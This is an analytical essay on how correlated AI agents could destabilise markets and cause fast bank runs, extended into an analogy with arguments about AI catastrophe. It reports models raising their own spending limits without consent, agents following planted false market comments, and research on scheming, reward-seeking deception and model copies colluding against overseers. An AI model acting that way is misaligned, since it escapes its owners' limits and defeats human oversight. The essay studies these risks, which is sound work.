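In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models make similar trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, along with recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, then measured how similar the rest was for each of the 21 pairs of models.

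More capable models, as measured by general tests unrelated to finance, were more alike, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' result on accuracy. Having the same developer made no significant difference. But each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Weak models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with any other model. The trades that remained were not necessarily mistakes, since they could include sensible responses to trends or analysts' views.

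If σ² is the variance of this part of one trader's behaviour and ρ the average correlation between traders, the variance of the average over N traders is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as more traders join. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of about 0.010. With 100 traders, the variance would therefore stay close to 0.010. If the traders were independent, it would fall to about 0.0002.

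Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As AI traders replaced the random ones, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value. Acting alike did no harm here because the AI traders were acting on accurate information.

In another test, every AI trader received eight comments per round claiming the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling the trader to use a lower figure. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

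This shows that a common false report can turn helpful traders into harmful ones. But Ross and colleagues did not give different false reports to different traders, so the test does not separate the effect of receiving the same information from the effect of being misled. The traders were also partly following an instruction in a market comment, which an agent should perhaps refuse to do.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, offer a broader theory of why adding more agents does not remove the risk from a shared model. They recommend limiting dependence on any single underlying model before trouble starts. Their numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the risk in real markets. If Ross and colleagues are right about developers, buying models from several companies may not be enough. Combining leading and weaker models might make the agents more independent,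 but few firms would want to trust a weaker model with their money.

### Following the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether AI agents imitate other traders by repeating a 2009 experiment in which Cipriani and Guarino had studied 32 finance professionals in London. Participants trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each has a private signal about its value that is right 70% of the time, and can see the price and earlier trades. Before learning their signal, traders say what they would do if it were good and if it were bad. They are herding if they would follow the majority either way.

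In one version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders should always follow their own signals. The AI agents did so in 61% of decisions and people in 46%. In the other version, the price adjusts slowly, so following the crowd can be profitable. The table shows the results of this version, including a test in which agents received instructions explaining when herding would be profitable.

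| | People | AI agents | AI agents told when to herd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in which herding would pay | 40% | 37% | 82% |
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |

Without this advice, the agents mostly ignored the information in earlier trades. For example, after four purchases and one sale, one agent facing a price of 62 valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so the agent should have bought with either signal.

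Hansen and Lee got agents to herd by telling them when it would be profitable, which raised the agents' average expected profit from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Telling them only to act as professional traders working for a firm's profit barely changed their behaviour. A firm that trains its agents for profit might produce the same herding, but no firm knows in advance when herding will be profitable.

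Hansen and Lee conclude that AI could reduce bubbles caused by herding, but they note that they did not study monoculture. Their traders had separate signals. If 100 such agents bought the same signal from one vendor, about 97 would follow it and trade in the same direction. Reluctance to imitate others therefore protects a market only if agents have different information. AI traders may also use less varied strategies than people do, as *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found in a different experimental market.

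The four models in the experiment, all from 2024 and early 2025, behaved differently. Hansen and Lee (2026) report that when the price fully reflected earlier trades, Llama 3 followed its own signal in 98% of decisions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in only 37%. When the colours were changed so that red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong choice every time, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. All the traders using Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore made the same mistake, which a mixture of models would have limited.

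### When copies disagree

Copies of one model can form different beliefs, as the language-model investors in the mutual fund experiment did. This is evidence against the simplest version of the premise, that identical agents always act identically.

But agents that disagree every day can still cause a run. Suppose 100 copies of a model each have a 10% chance of withdrawing on three days out of four, and a 90% chance on the fourth, when they all read bad news. Their average chance is 30%, as before, and every day some withdraw while others stay, but withdrawals pass the tipping point on a quarter of all days.

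The danger therefore depends on how much the same news changes every agent's chance of withdrawing, and disagreement at one moment is a poor measure of that. The mutual fund investors disagreed only when both outcomes were possible, so their behaviour did shift together as conditions changed. That disagreement could still prevent a run if it kept withdrawals below the tipping point.

Agents that act alike at first can also stop doing so as they respond to the results. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI agents made extremely similar choices on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on the rules of the market. A popular carrier can fill up or raise its price, which gives customers a reason to go elsewhere. In a bank run, by contrast, each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw.

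### What to measure in working agents

These experiments did not test agents with real owners' money, instructions and limits. An auditor could send the same test signals to agents at many firms and record what each would do and how quickly. Changing only the data, then only the model, would show how much each makes the agents act alike. Telling the agents what others had done would test whether they deliberately match them. The signals should range from reassuring to alarming, to show how much the whole group's chance of leaving changes.

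Records of actual withdrawals could show how often many agents withdraw money within the same hour. An auditor would need to compare these with withdrawals from accounts that people manage, since people and agents may both have good reason to react to the same news. It would also help to know which models and data vendors the agents use and how much money depends on each. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) lists differences between agents, concentration of infrastructure and visibility to supervisors among the features that may affect financial stability.

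Some of these tests should simulate a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents defer to each other more under stress, their actions can become correlated even without a shared shock. Agents that act independently in calm conditions might therefore start acting alike just as withdrawals begin to rise.

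## Observation of deployed systems: AI agents and bank deposits in 2026

As of mid-November 2026, nobody appears to have traced a bank run to AI agents. But agents now have access to some customers' accounts, and economists and officials have warned that they could draw low-interest deposits out of banks or make a run much faster. The evidence so far is more about the loss of these deposits than about faster runs.

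### How much money agents can move

In late October the news site Axios reported that American banks had found AI agents active in customers' accounts. According to Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026), many seemed to be using login details customers had given them, though some seemed to have got in without permission. An agent that logs in as a customer can in principle do whatever the bank's website lets the customer do, including transferring her savings.

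An official bank connection may let an AI agent view accounts but not move money. Muse, a personal assistant from Meta, connects to American banks through the data company Plaid. World Journal's *AI幫你自動搬錢賺高利息 新型「銀行擠兌」要來了* reports that users can view their balances, transactions, investments and mortgages through this connection, and that Plaid's notice does not mention transfers between accounts. BTC-ECHO's *Unterschätzte Gefahr durch KI-Agenten* describes Muse as already moving money on its own. Plaid's notice is the better evidence because Plaid supplies the connection.

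Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, discussed the banks' findings in Milan on 16 November in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports him as saying that large banks had encountered AI agents trying to make transactions when the bank could not check whether the agents were genuine or whether the customer had agreed. He named no banks and did not say how many incidents there had been, so the scale of the problem is unclear.

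Barr was talking about households' retail accounts. Deposit insurance covers most households in full, so their agents have little reason to move money out of a bank that might fail. The depositors who ran from Silicon Valley Bank were mostly companies with uninsured money.

AI agents make cryptocurrency payments by themselves. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* cites a count of more than 138 million transactions that AI systems had started through x402, a payment standard from Coinbase. Most were tiny payments for computing power or access to AI models, so they don't show that people trust agents with their savings.

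### What the warnings describe

On 27 September Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, published an essay titled "Is an agentic bank run coming?". He compared the average American current account, which pays 0.1% a year, with 11 accounts at online banks and financial technology companies that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A balance of $10,000 earns $10 a year at 0.1% and $500 at 5%. Slok expects that AI agents may soon move money to higher-paying accounts automatically. If every household used them, he argues, banks could lose much of the low-interest deposits they lend out, and the whole financial system would have a problem.

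Universal use is an extreme assumption. In a July survey of 4,000 American adults, about 40% had asked an AI system for financial advice, according to World Journal's *AI協助家庭理財追高利 經濟學家：恐引爆銀行擠兌潮*, but asking for advice is very different from giving a system control of an account. Apollo also has an interest in the subject because it competes with banks for borrowers by lending to companies, and for savers by selling retirement savings products through its insurer, Athene.

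World Journal puts American households' current accounts and cash at $5.4 trillion in mid-2026. If $1.6 trillion of this earns no interest, and banks had to pay 3% to keep it, they would spend about $48 billion more a year. That is less than $1 billion a week across more than 4,000 banks. Such a loss of income could badly hurt profits, but it would be far slower and more widely spread than the run in which depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from one bank in eight hours.

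Barr, speaking for himself and not for the Federal Reserve, warned that an agent might notice a better interest rate or a sign of instability and move a customer's money at once. If many customers used similar agents, a run could develop within minutes, before banks could manage their cash or regulators could step in. Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) rightly notes that this was a possible scenario, not a run that had happened.

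The idea is older than the current agents. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) described tools that would instantly move deposits between banks according to criteria the customer set, such as interest or perceived safety. According to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*, the economist Simon Johnson told a congressional subcommittee that deposits could leave in seconds once AI systems spot a weakness, but nobody has measured this. Even if an agent decides in seconds, payment systems and the bank's own checks limit how fast the money moves.

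Other official warnings are mainly about trading. *Agents of Change, Indeed*, from the newsletter rationals, quotes a 30 June speech by Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England. She suggested that regulators consider "circuit breakers or kill switches" to stop trading across a market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said. The newsletter adds that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had called for tighter safeguards on such agents earlier in June. Stopping bank withdrawals can do more harm than the inconvenience most people face when share trading stops for an hour, because it can leave a company unable to pay its staff.

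A false report could also prompt agents to withdraw deposits. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) recalls an 1814 fraud in which a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with false news that Napoleon was dead. Share prices in London rose before anyone exposed the hoax. Danielsson argues that a convincing fake report of a failing bank could now start a run before anyone could check it. Some American banks survived earlier runs after their owners brought in money or examiners found them solvent, but agents that withdrew deposits within minutes would leave no time for either.

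### Leaving for interest and leaving out of fear

The "agentic bank run" Slok describes is mostly a steady drain of deposits. Moving $10,000 from an account paying 0.1% to one paying 5% earns a customer another $490 a year, so each day of waiting costs her $1.34, whether or not anyone else has left. Other customers' departures may even help her if the bank raises its rates to stop them.

In a run, by contrast, each withdrawal makes the next one more urgent. In the earlier example, the treasurer with $10 million at Silicon Valley Bank stood to lose $975,000 if the bank failed before she withdrew, and every withdrawal by another company made that loss more likely. This effect, called strategic complementarity, gives depositors who already prefer to leave a reason to hurry.

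The money also goes to different places. When an agent moves savings to an online bank for a better rate, banks as a group keep the deposits but pay more for them. Agents worried about safety would choose a very large bank or government debt, as many treasurers did in March 2023, and smaller banks would lose deposits at the same time.

Agents could also cause a run directly. Phillips, a business school professor writing for the newsletter Fintech Takes, describes uninsured depositors whose agents each decide that a bank has become riskier and move the money. This could happen without the agents communicating or even knowing about each other, if they read the same bad news and had similar instructions about risk.

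Millions of agents could also move deposits for a better rate on the same morning, for instance after one online bank raised its rate. A bank that lost these deposits might then run short of cash even though no customer was afraid. This would not be a run at first, but uninsured depositors who saw the outflow might not be able to tell it from one.

### How a drain can turn into a run

A slow loss of deposits can make a later run possible, even if the bank can sell all its assets at full market price. Drechsler, Savov, Schnabl and Wang (2023) explain why in *Deposit Franchise Runs*. The deposit franchise is the value a bank gets from paying depositors less than the market interest rate. This value rises when interest rates rise, which helps offset the fall in the price of the bank's bonds, but the bank has it only as long as the depositors stay.

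A hypothetical bank owes its depositors $100 and has bonds that would sell for $92 today. It pays depositors two percentage points less than the market rate and expects to keep their money for six years. Ignoring running costs and discounting, each dollar of deposits is then worth 12 cents to the bank, or $12 in total. The bank is worth $92 + $12 − $100 = $4 to its owners. Each dollar withdrawn reduces that value by 12 cents, so the bank can lose $33 of deposits before it becomes insolvent.

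If agents start looking for better rates, the bank can either let some deposits go or keep them by paying every depositor half a percentage point more.

| Situation | Value of the cheap deposits | What the bank is worth to its owners | Further withdrawals it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents arrive | $12.00 | $4.00 | $33 |
| Agents have moved $20 elsewhere | $9.60 | $1.60 | $13 |
| The bank pays more and nobody leaves | $9.00 | $1.00 | $11 |

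Suppose $30 of the original deposits are uninsured. Before the agents arrive, the bank would stay solvent even if every uninsured depositor left, so none of them has a reason to run. Once insured households have moved $20, the bank can survive only another $13 of withdrawals. Uninsured depositors now have a reason to leave if they expect each other to, so "all run" has become an equilibrium. The result is the same if the bank instead pays more interest to keep the households' deposits. The households' agents were only looking for better rates, but they have created the conditions for a panic among other customers.

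This depends on the $8 loss on the bonds. If the bonds were still worth $100, the bank could pay every depositor even if all of them left, and the owners would bear the whole cost of losing the cheap deposits. Drechsler and colleagues find that the danger is greatest when interest rates are high, because the deposit franchise then makes up more of the bank's value. A bank that avoids long-term bonds loses income when rates fall. If it has many uninsured deposits, it cannot fully protect itself against both runs and falling rates. Jiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about American banks in 2023.

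Digital banking seems to have made deposits more sensitive to interest rates even before AI agents arrived. Koont, Santos and Zingales (2023) found in *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"* that when the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, deposits flow out faster from banks with digital platforms than from other banks, and the digital banks' interest costs rise more. These banks' deposit franchises are therefore worth less just when they need them to cover losses on bonds.

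Digital banks may attract customers who pay more attention to rates anyway, so the technology may not explain the whole difference. These customers still had to compare accounts and decide to move. An agent could do this for them every day, so agents might have a larger effect than banking apps, though no one has yet measured it.

### Why banks restrict outside agents

Several large banks changed their terms or warned customers in October 2026 in response to AI agents. The table is based on EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*, which draws on reporting by Yahoo Finance and Snopes.

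| Institution | Position on outside AI agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Bans customers from sharing login details with them |
| Citi | Warns customers not to let them use accounts or make transactions |
| Bank of America | Cautions against sharing login details and says customers may be responsible for the results |
| Wells Fargo | From 24 November, treats an authorised agent's transactions as the customer's own |
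| PNC | From December, bans them from making transactions without the bank's permission |
| Charles Schwab | Has taken steps to block unauthorised agents that try to move money |

These policies are not a general ban. Wells Fargo accepts in its terms that customers will use agents, but makes the customers bear the risk. It is uncertain how far such terms are enforceable, because consumer protection law may still limit what a customer owes after an unauthorised transfer.

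The banks have good security reasons for caution. BTC-ECHO reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten AI models with digital wallets and found that nine could raise their own spending limits without a person's consent. A thief who obtained an agent's login details could also empty an account.

But banks profit from customers who do not move their money. Parkiet's *Agenci AI mogą znajdować klientom lepsze od bankowych depozyty* notes that inertia and the nuisance of changing accounts have long let banks pay very low rates. It quotes Bank of America analyst Ebrahim Poonawala, who in a note to clients called the movement of spare cash to better-paying alternatives a real threat to the industry's interest margin. Rules that keep agents out protect this margin, even if that is not their purpose.

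A bank concerned only about security could offer a safe connection that the customer could limit or cancel, and let agents use it to send money to competitors. The technology investor David Sacks, quoted by Blaze Media, says American Express already has an authorised connection to Muse. He supports letting agents view accounts first and being more careful about letting them move money. This would address many of the security concerns, although customers could still move money themselves on an agent's advice.

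Analysts at Bank of America expect banks to build their own AI tools, which would reduce the risk to the banks, according to Mediafax's *IA ar putea da peste cap sistemul bancar*. Customers might gain less from these tools, because a bank has little reason to offer an assistant that sends deposits to a competitor. Barr also warned that AI systems giving financial advice might favour their provider's own products.

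### Safeguards and who would pay for them

Barr called for strict identity checks, explicit consent for each action and technical limits on what an agent can do. Banks would have to pay for new systems, since their present ones assume a human customer. Pape (2026) reports in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that two industry leaders made this point at a conference in June. Identity checks would reduce theft and mistakes, but they would not stop a run by agents whose owners had authorised them.

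Requiring a person to approve each transfer would cost savers little in ordinary times, when a day's delay loses them $1.34 in interest on $10,000. It might slow a run that began at night. But it does not prevent a fast run in working hours, since people ordered the withdrawals from Silicon Valley Bank. The requirement would also favour companies with finance staff on duty over those without. Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does.

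Limiting how much an agent can move would give a bank more time. If agents could withdraw no more than a tenth of each original balance per day, the invented bank that can lose $33 of its $100 in deposits would stay solvent until the fourth day, even if every agent withdrew the maximum. Banks would have to enforce the limit themselves, because the models in the wallet test easily raised their own limits. Customers could still withdraw more by hand, so those who relied entirely on agents would be the last to get their money out.

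Datos Insights' *The Coming Epistemological Crisis Will Test Banking's Trust Infrastructure* proposes "intentional friction" for rapid transfers by AI agents. This is a milder form of suspending withdrawals, and it would hurt people who need their money that day. If only one bank introduced delays, it might also lose customers to faster competitors, so a common rule would probably work better.

Authorities could also respond faster. An interview with Banking Dive about runs by AI agents included a proposal for the Federal Reserve to see in real time, even at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, which assets each bank could pledge for a loan. Banks and the Federal Reserve would pay for this, and depositors would not have to wait for their money. The change would help a sound bank that was short of cash. It would do less for a bank that depends on low-interest deposits, because a loan at the market rate does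 not replace the income the bank loses when those deposits leave.

Wider deposit insurance would remove the reason to run by putting the risk on the insurer and the banks that fund it. Fixed-term accounts would commit customers to stay, much as coalitions did in the experiment by Fu and colleagues, but savers would give up access to their money and usually want more interest in return.

Making customers liable for their agents' mistakes does not prevent bank runs. Better Markets' *when the machine decides liability* argues that courts and firms can divide responsibility for an individual error, but that the harder problem arises when many agents trained on the same few models act faster than people can respond. An agent that withdraws an uninsured deposit from a failing bank has made no mistake, because it has protected its owner, but the loss falls on the depositors who remain.

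## Argument by analogy: does catastrophe need a consistent goal?

The possibility that AI agents could bring down a bank while serving their owners well suggests a broader argument about AI catastrophe:

1. A panic run destroys value although nobody taking part aims at the destruction.
2. It happens because waiting becomes more costly as others leave. Shared signals and fast withdrawals can make it more likely and harder to stop.
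3. Populations of AI agents may combine these features, in banking and elsewhere.
4. An AI catastrophe therefore need not involve a system that pursues one harmful goal across many situations.

The first premise requires only that such runs can happen. Theory and laboratory experiments support it, though economists dispute how often sound banks fail this way. The essential part of the second premise is the growing cost of waiting. If a bank could pay everyone in full, its depositors could all hear the same news and withdraw within a second without harming each other.

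The third premise is the least certain. AI agents have caused runs on simulated banks and often make similar choices, but nobody appears to have traced a real run to them. The conclusion is also modest, because it is about what could happen, not how likely it is. "Catastrophe" has to mean something much worse than a failed bank, since the writers discussed here are mostly concerned with human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

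### When the danger comes from a goal

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an AI system might scheme, meaning that it behaves well in training in order to gain power later. The system would have to understand that it is in training and care about what happens after the period over which training rewards it. It would also have to expect that doing well now will bring more power later, to itself or to other AI systems. Carlsmith worries that many different goals could lead to scheming, because power helps achieve most of them.

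He puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, but only for a system that is already coherently goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat more capable than a human. He calls a system goal-directed if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans for achieving its objectives. He warns that this assumption is not "innocuous", and that scheming may need an especially high standard of coherence. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that advanced systems would meet the conditions would put the probability of scheming at 10%.

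Carlsmith rightly does not treat the other 90% as safe. He notes, for example, that a system interested only in its immediate reward could still deceive people to get it. Bank runs suggest a different reason for caution. A depositor has to keep her goal only until she has her money, so AI agents too inconsistent to carry out a long plan could still take part in a run.

### When the danger comes from the situation

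Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents leaves out risks that come from the structure of a situation, where changing one agent's behaviour would not change the danger much. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. A full run on Diamond's bank fits this description, because one depositor who changes her mind cannot stop it.

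The argument's historical example is the First World War. European railway timetables were so closely linked that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn defensive decisions and uncertainty into a large war, although historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes failures between agents with the same goal, which it calls miscoordination, from failures between agents with different goals. The paper reports a small experiment with two models that had the same harmless goal. One was trained to follow American driving rules and moved right for emergency vehicles, while the other was trained to follow Indian rules and moved left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for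 models without this training.

A bank run belongs to the second kind, which Hammond and colleagues call conflict, because each depositor cares about her own money. They think that as AI improves, better communication will tend to solve miscoordination, but greater ability could make conflict worse. They also argue that aligning each AI system with the values of the person or firm it serves is not enough. In a bank run, for example, an agent that serves its owner well may be the first to withdraw her money.

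Competition can have a similar effect over a longer period, as the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, companies adopt software that takes over management, and those that do not adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other until they no longer need human workers. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch also retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and the ending is the same.

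Critch concludes that correcting one company or AI system may not be enough, because others would continue the process. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where persuading everyone to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. Deposit insurance likewise changes every depositor's incentive at once, rather than relying on one of them to leave their money in the bank during a run.

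But the companies in Critch's story do have harmful goals. Training gave them objectives that people don't understand, and people discover too late that these objectives conflict with human survival. If every company did what its shareholders wanted, it is less clear why companies would use up the water those shareholders drink. Competition might push them to, and Critch adds that countries with strict rules would fall behind those with looser ones. The story therefore supports the idea that competition can make bad goals more dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that good goals would lead to the same end.

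### What a bank run can prove

A panic run refutes some claims about disasters and leaves others standing.

| Claim | Does a panic run refute it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody must aim at the disaster | Yes: the bank's failure harms the depositors who cause it |
| Somebody must want something harmful in itself | Yes: depositors only want their own money |
| Somebody must pursue the same goal for a long time | Yes: a depositor can stop once she has been paid |
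| The agents involved must have goals | No: every depositor has one |
| A permanent disaster needs somebody who keeps pursuing a harmful goal | No: the damage from a run is limited |

Depositors consistently try to protect their money, so a bank run is not an example of disaster without goals. Rajan and Ruaño's rule-based depositors made no plans, but their rules still represented people who want to keep their money.

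A run also requires a fragile promise made beforehand. The bank chose to make that promise and regulators allowed it, so both accepted the risk, even if they had good reasons. People can therefore be responsible for a disaster that nobody intended.

### Would the damage last?

The damage from a run has limits. Depositors and owners cannot lose more than they put in, somebody can later finish the buildings that borrowers had to abandon, and a government can step in with a guarantee. A catastrophe is permanent only if the destruction is beyond repair or something keeps people from recovering.

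Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives an example of each kind of danger. In the first part, AI systems become very good at achieving whatever people can measure, such as profits or lower reported crime. These measures gradually diverge from what people care about, and human reasoning loses its influence over society. In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well while doing so helps them gain it.

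Such systems could then fail together during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. When a few automated systems go wrong, they worsen the disturbance and put other systems in conditions unlike those of their training, so those go wrong too. As in a bank run, each failure makes the next more likely. But Christiano says this differs from an ordinary accident mainly because it leaves behind powerful systems that still seek influence and that people probably cannot remove. Persistent goals matter in his account partly because they prevent recovery.

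*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control without any coordinated attempt to seize power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI systems did most of the work, companies that kept human workers would lose to competitors, and households would have less to spend. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters, and the companies could use their wealth to keep the rules favourable. By the time people wanted to reverse the change, they might no longer have the power to do so.

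This supports the numbered argument's conclusion, but by a different mechanism. Replacing workers, like overfishing, may be profitable regardless of what competitors do. A believable guarantee can stop a bank run, but a similar reassurance would not remove a company's reason to cut costs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption is a weakness, since people would keep much of their bargaining power if progress stalled while they still did most of the work. A run doesn't require uninterrupted progress, because the agents only need to be able to act on a signal.

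Slow and fast dangers can also combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Similarly, on a smaller scale, customers who leave a bank for better interest rates make it less able to survive a later panic.

### Would copies of one model stay?

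Agents that run on the same model might avoid a panic by reasoning about each other. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player facing a near-copy of itself might cooperate because it expects that the copy will probably make the same choice. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. Under evidential decision theory, the philosophical theory behind it, an agent should consider what its choice would reveal about the world as well as what it would cause.

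If copies of one model manage the money of all 75 patient depositors in Diamond's bank, each depositor gets 1.813 when all stay and about 1.00 on average when all run. A copy that is sure the others will choose as it does should stay. A less certain copy might think the others will all match its choice with probability q and otherwise all do the opposite. Staying then pays 1.813q on average and running pays 1.00q + 1.28(1 − q), so it should still stay if q is above about 61%.

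Real depositors would probably use a mixture of models. The next table assumes that every patient depositor without a copy of the model runs.

| Patient depositors using the model | Each gets if all copies stay | A copy gets if it alone leaves | Average if all copies run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.69 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 75 | 1.81 | 1.28 | 1.00 |

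With 30 copies, the agents do better by running, even if they act as a group. With 50, no copy gains by leaving if the others stay, so each only needs confidence that the others will stay, and knowing that they are copies could provide it. The theory matters most with 40, where the copies do better if they all stay than if they all run, but each would gain by leaving alone. A copy will stay only if it treats its own choice as evidence about what the other 39 will do. Other decision theorists reject this reasoning because one copy's departure would not cause the rest to leave.

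The reasoning could fail even when there are enough copies. An agent may not know which other depositors use its model. Copies may have different instructions from their owners, and the choice of an agent with an insured deposit reveals little about what an agent whose owner could lose millions will choose. If the bank's loans are bad, it may fail even if all the copies leave in the deposits they manage, and an agent often can't tell whether the loans are bad.

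Timing is another difficulty. Once an agent sees that half of the copies have left, its own choice to stay can no longer be evidence that those copies stayed. Even before that, an agent that notices it is inclined to withdraw has learned that its copies probably are too. This is a reason to hurry, unless it expects all of them to reason one step further and decide to stay.

Owners could also undermine the arrangement. If 40 copies are staying, the owner of one can gain by telling it to leave, and companies might advertise agents that get customers out first. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, sharing a model did not prevent most of the runs.

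Agents that could rely on their copies would also create a new risk. Some proposed safety methods use one AI system to check another, and Hammond and colleagues warn that these methods could fail if the two systems cooperated against their human overseers.

### Where else could a run happen?

The analogy would hold outside finance, and on a catastrophic scale, under these conditions:

1. People depend on an arrangement that breaks down if too many of those involved act at once.
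2. Acting becomes more attractive as others act or seem about to.
3. Many agents respond to the same signal in similar ways.
4. They act before anyone can correct a false alarm.
5. Nobody can credibly protect those who wait.
6. The damage is very large and hard to undo.

The first two make a run possible, and the next two make it more likely. The last two determine whether it could become a catastrophe.

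A nuclear crisis could meet all six. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that deterrence depends on a state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, even a state that wanted only to defend itself might feel pressure to strike first.

Suppose two such states use AI systems to interpret warnings and recommend a response. Each system's only goal is to limit damage to its own country. The table gives invented figures for that damage, with peace set at 0.

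| | Missiles well hidden | Missiles easy to find |
|---|---|---|
| It strikes and the other does not | 90 | 40 |
| Both strike | 95 | 70 |
| The other strikes and it does not | 100 | 100 |
| It should strike if the chance of an attack is above | 95% | 57% |

The last row comes from comparing the average damage from striking and from waiting. If p is the chance that the other state attacks, striking does 40 + 30p damage when missiles are easy to find, and waiting does 100p. The two are equal when p is 40/70, or about 57%.

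One night a software fault disables satellites that both states use. Each AI system treats this as a possible sign of attack and raises its estimate of p from 1% to 20%. Each recommends moving missiles out of their bases to protect them. When each system detects the other side's missiles moving, its estimate rises to 40%, and it recommends preparing to launch. The other side's preparations then raise the estimate to 60%.

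Both systems recommend a strike if the missiles are easy to find, but would still recommend waiting if they were well hidden. Neither state had planned to attack, but each has now become as dangerous as the other feared. If each step takes five minutes and finding the software fault takes an hour, the correction comes too late. No government above the two states could guarantee the safety of the one that waits.

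A human leader could refuse the recommendation, but would face the same incentives as the AI system. Asking several systems for a second opinion might not help. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that agents that share a weakness can all confidently reach the same wrong conclusion, and their agreement looks to an overseer like independent confirmation.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI systems can escalate a crisis. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents controlled eight simulated countries. All five models showed some form of escalation, even when the starting conditions were neutral and peaceful options were available. The study used older models in a simulation, so it does not show how likely a real crisis is to develop this way.

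With only two states, a change in one can make a large difference, unlike a change in one of a bank's thousands of depositors. If one state could prove that it would never strike first, the other would have no reason to fear waiting. This would be hard to prove, because a state planning an attack would make the same promise. Making missiles harder to find does not require that trust, and it raises the level of fear at which a strike makes sense from 57% to 95%, so the false alarm passes without a war.
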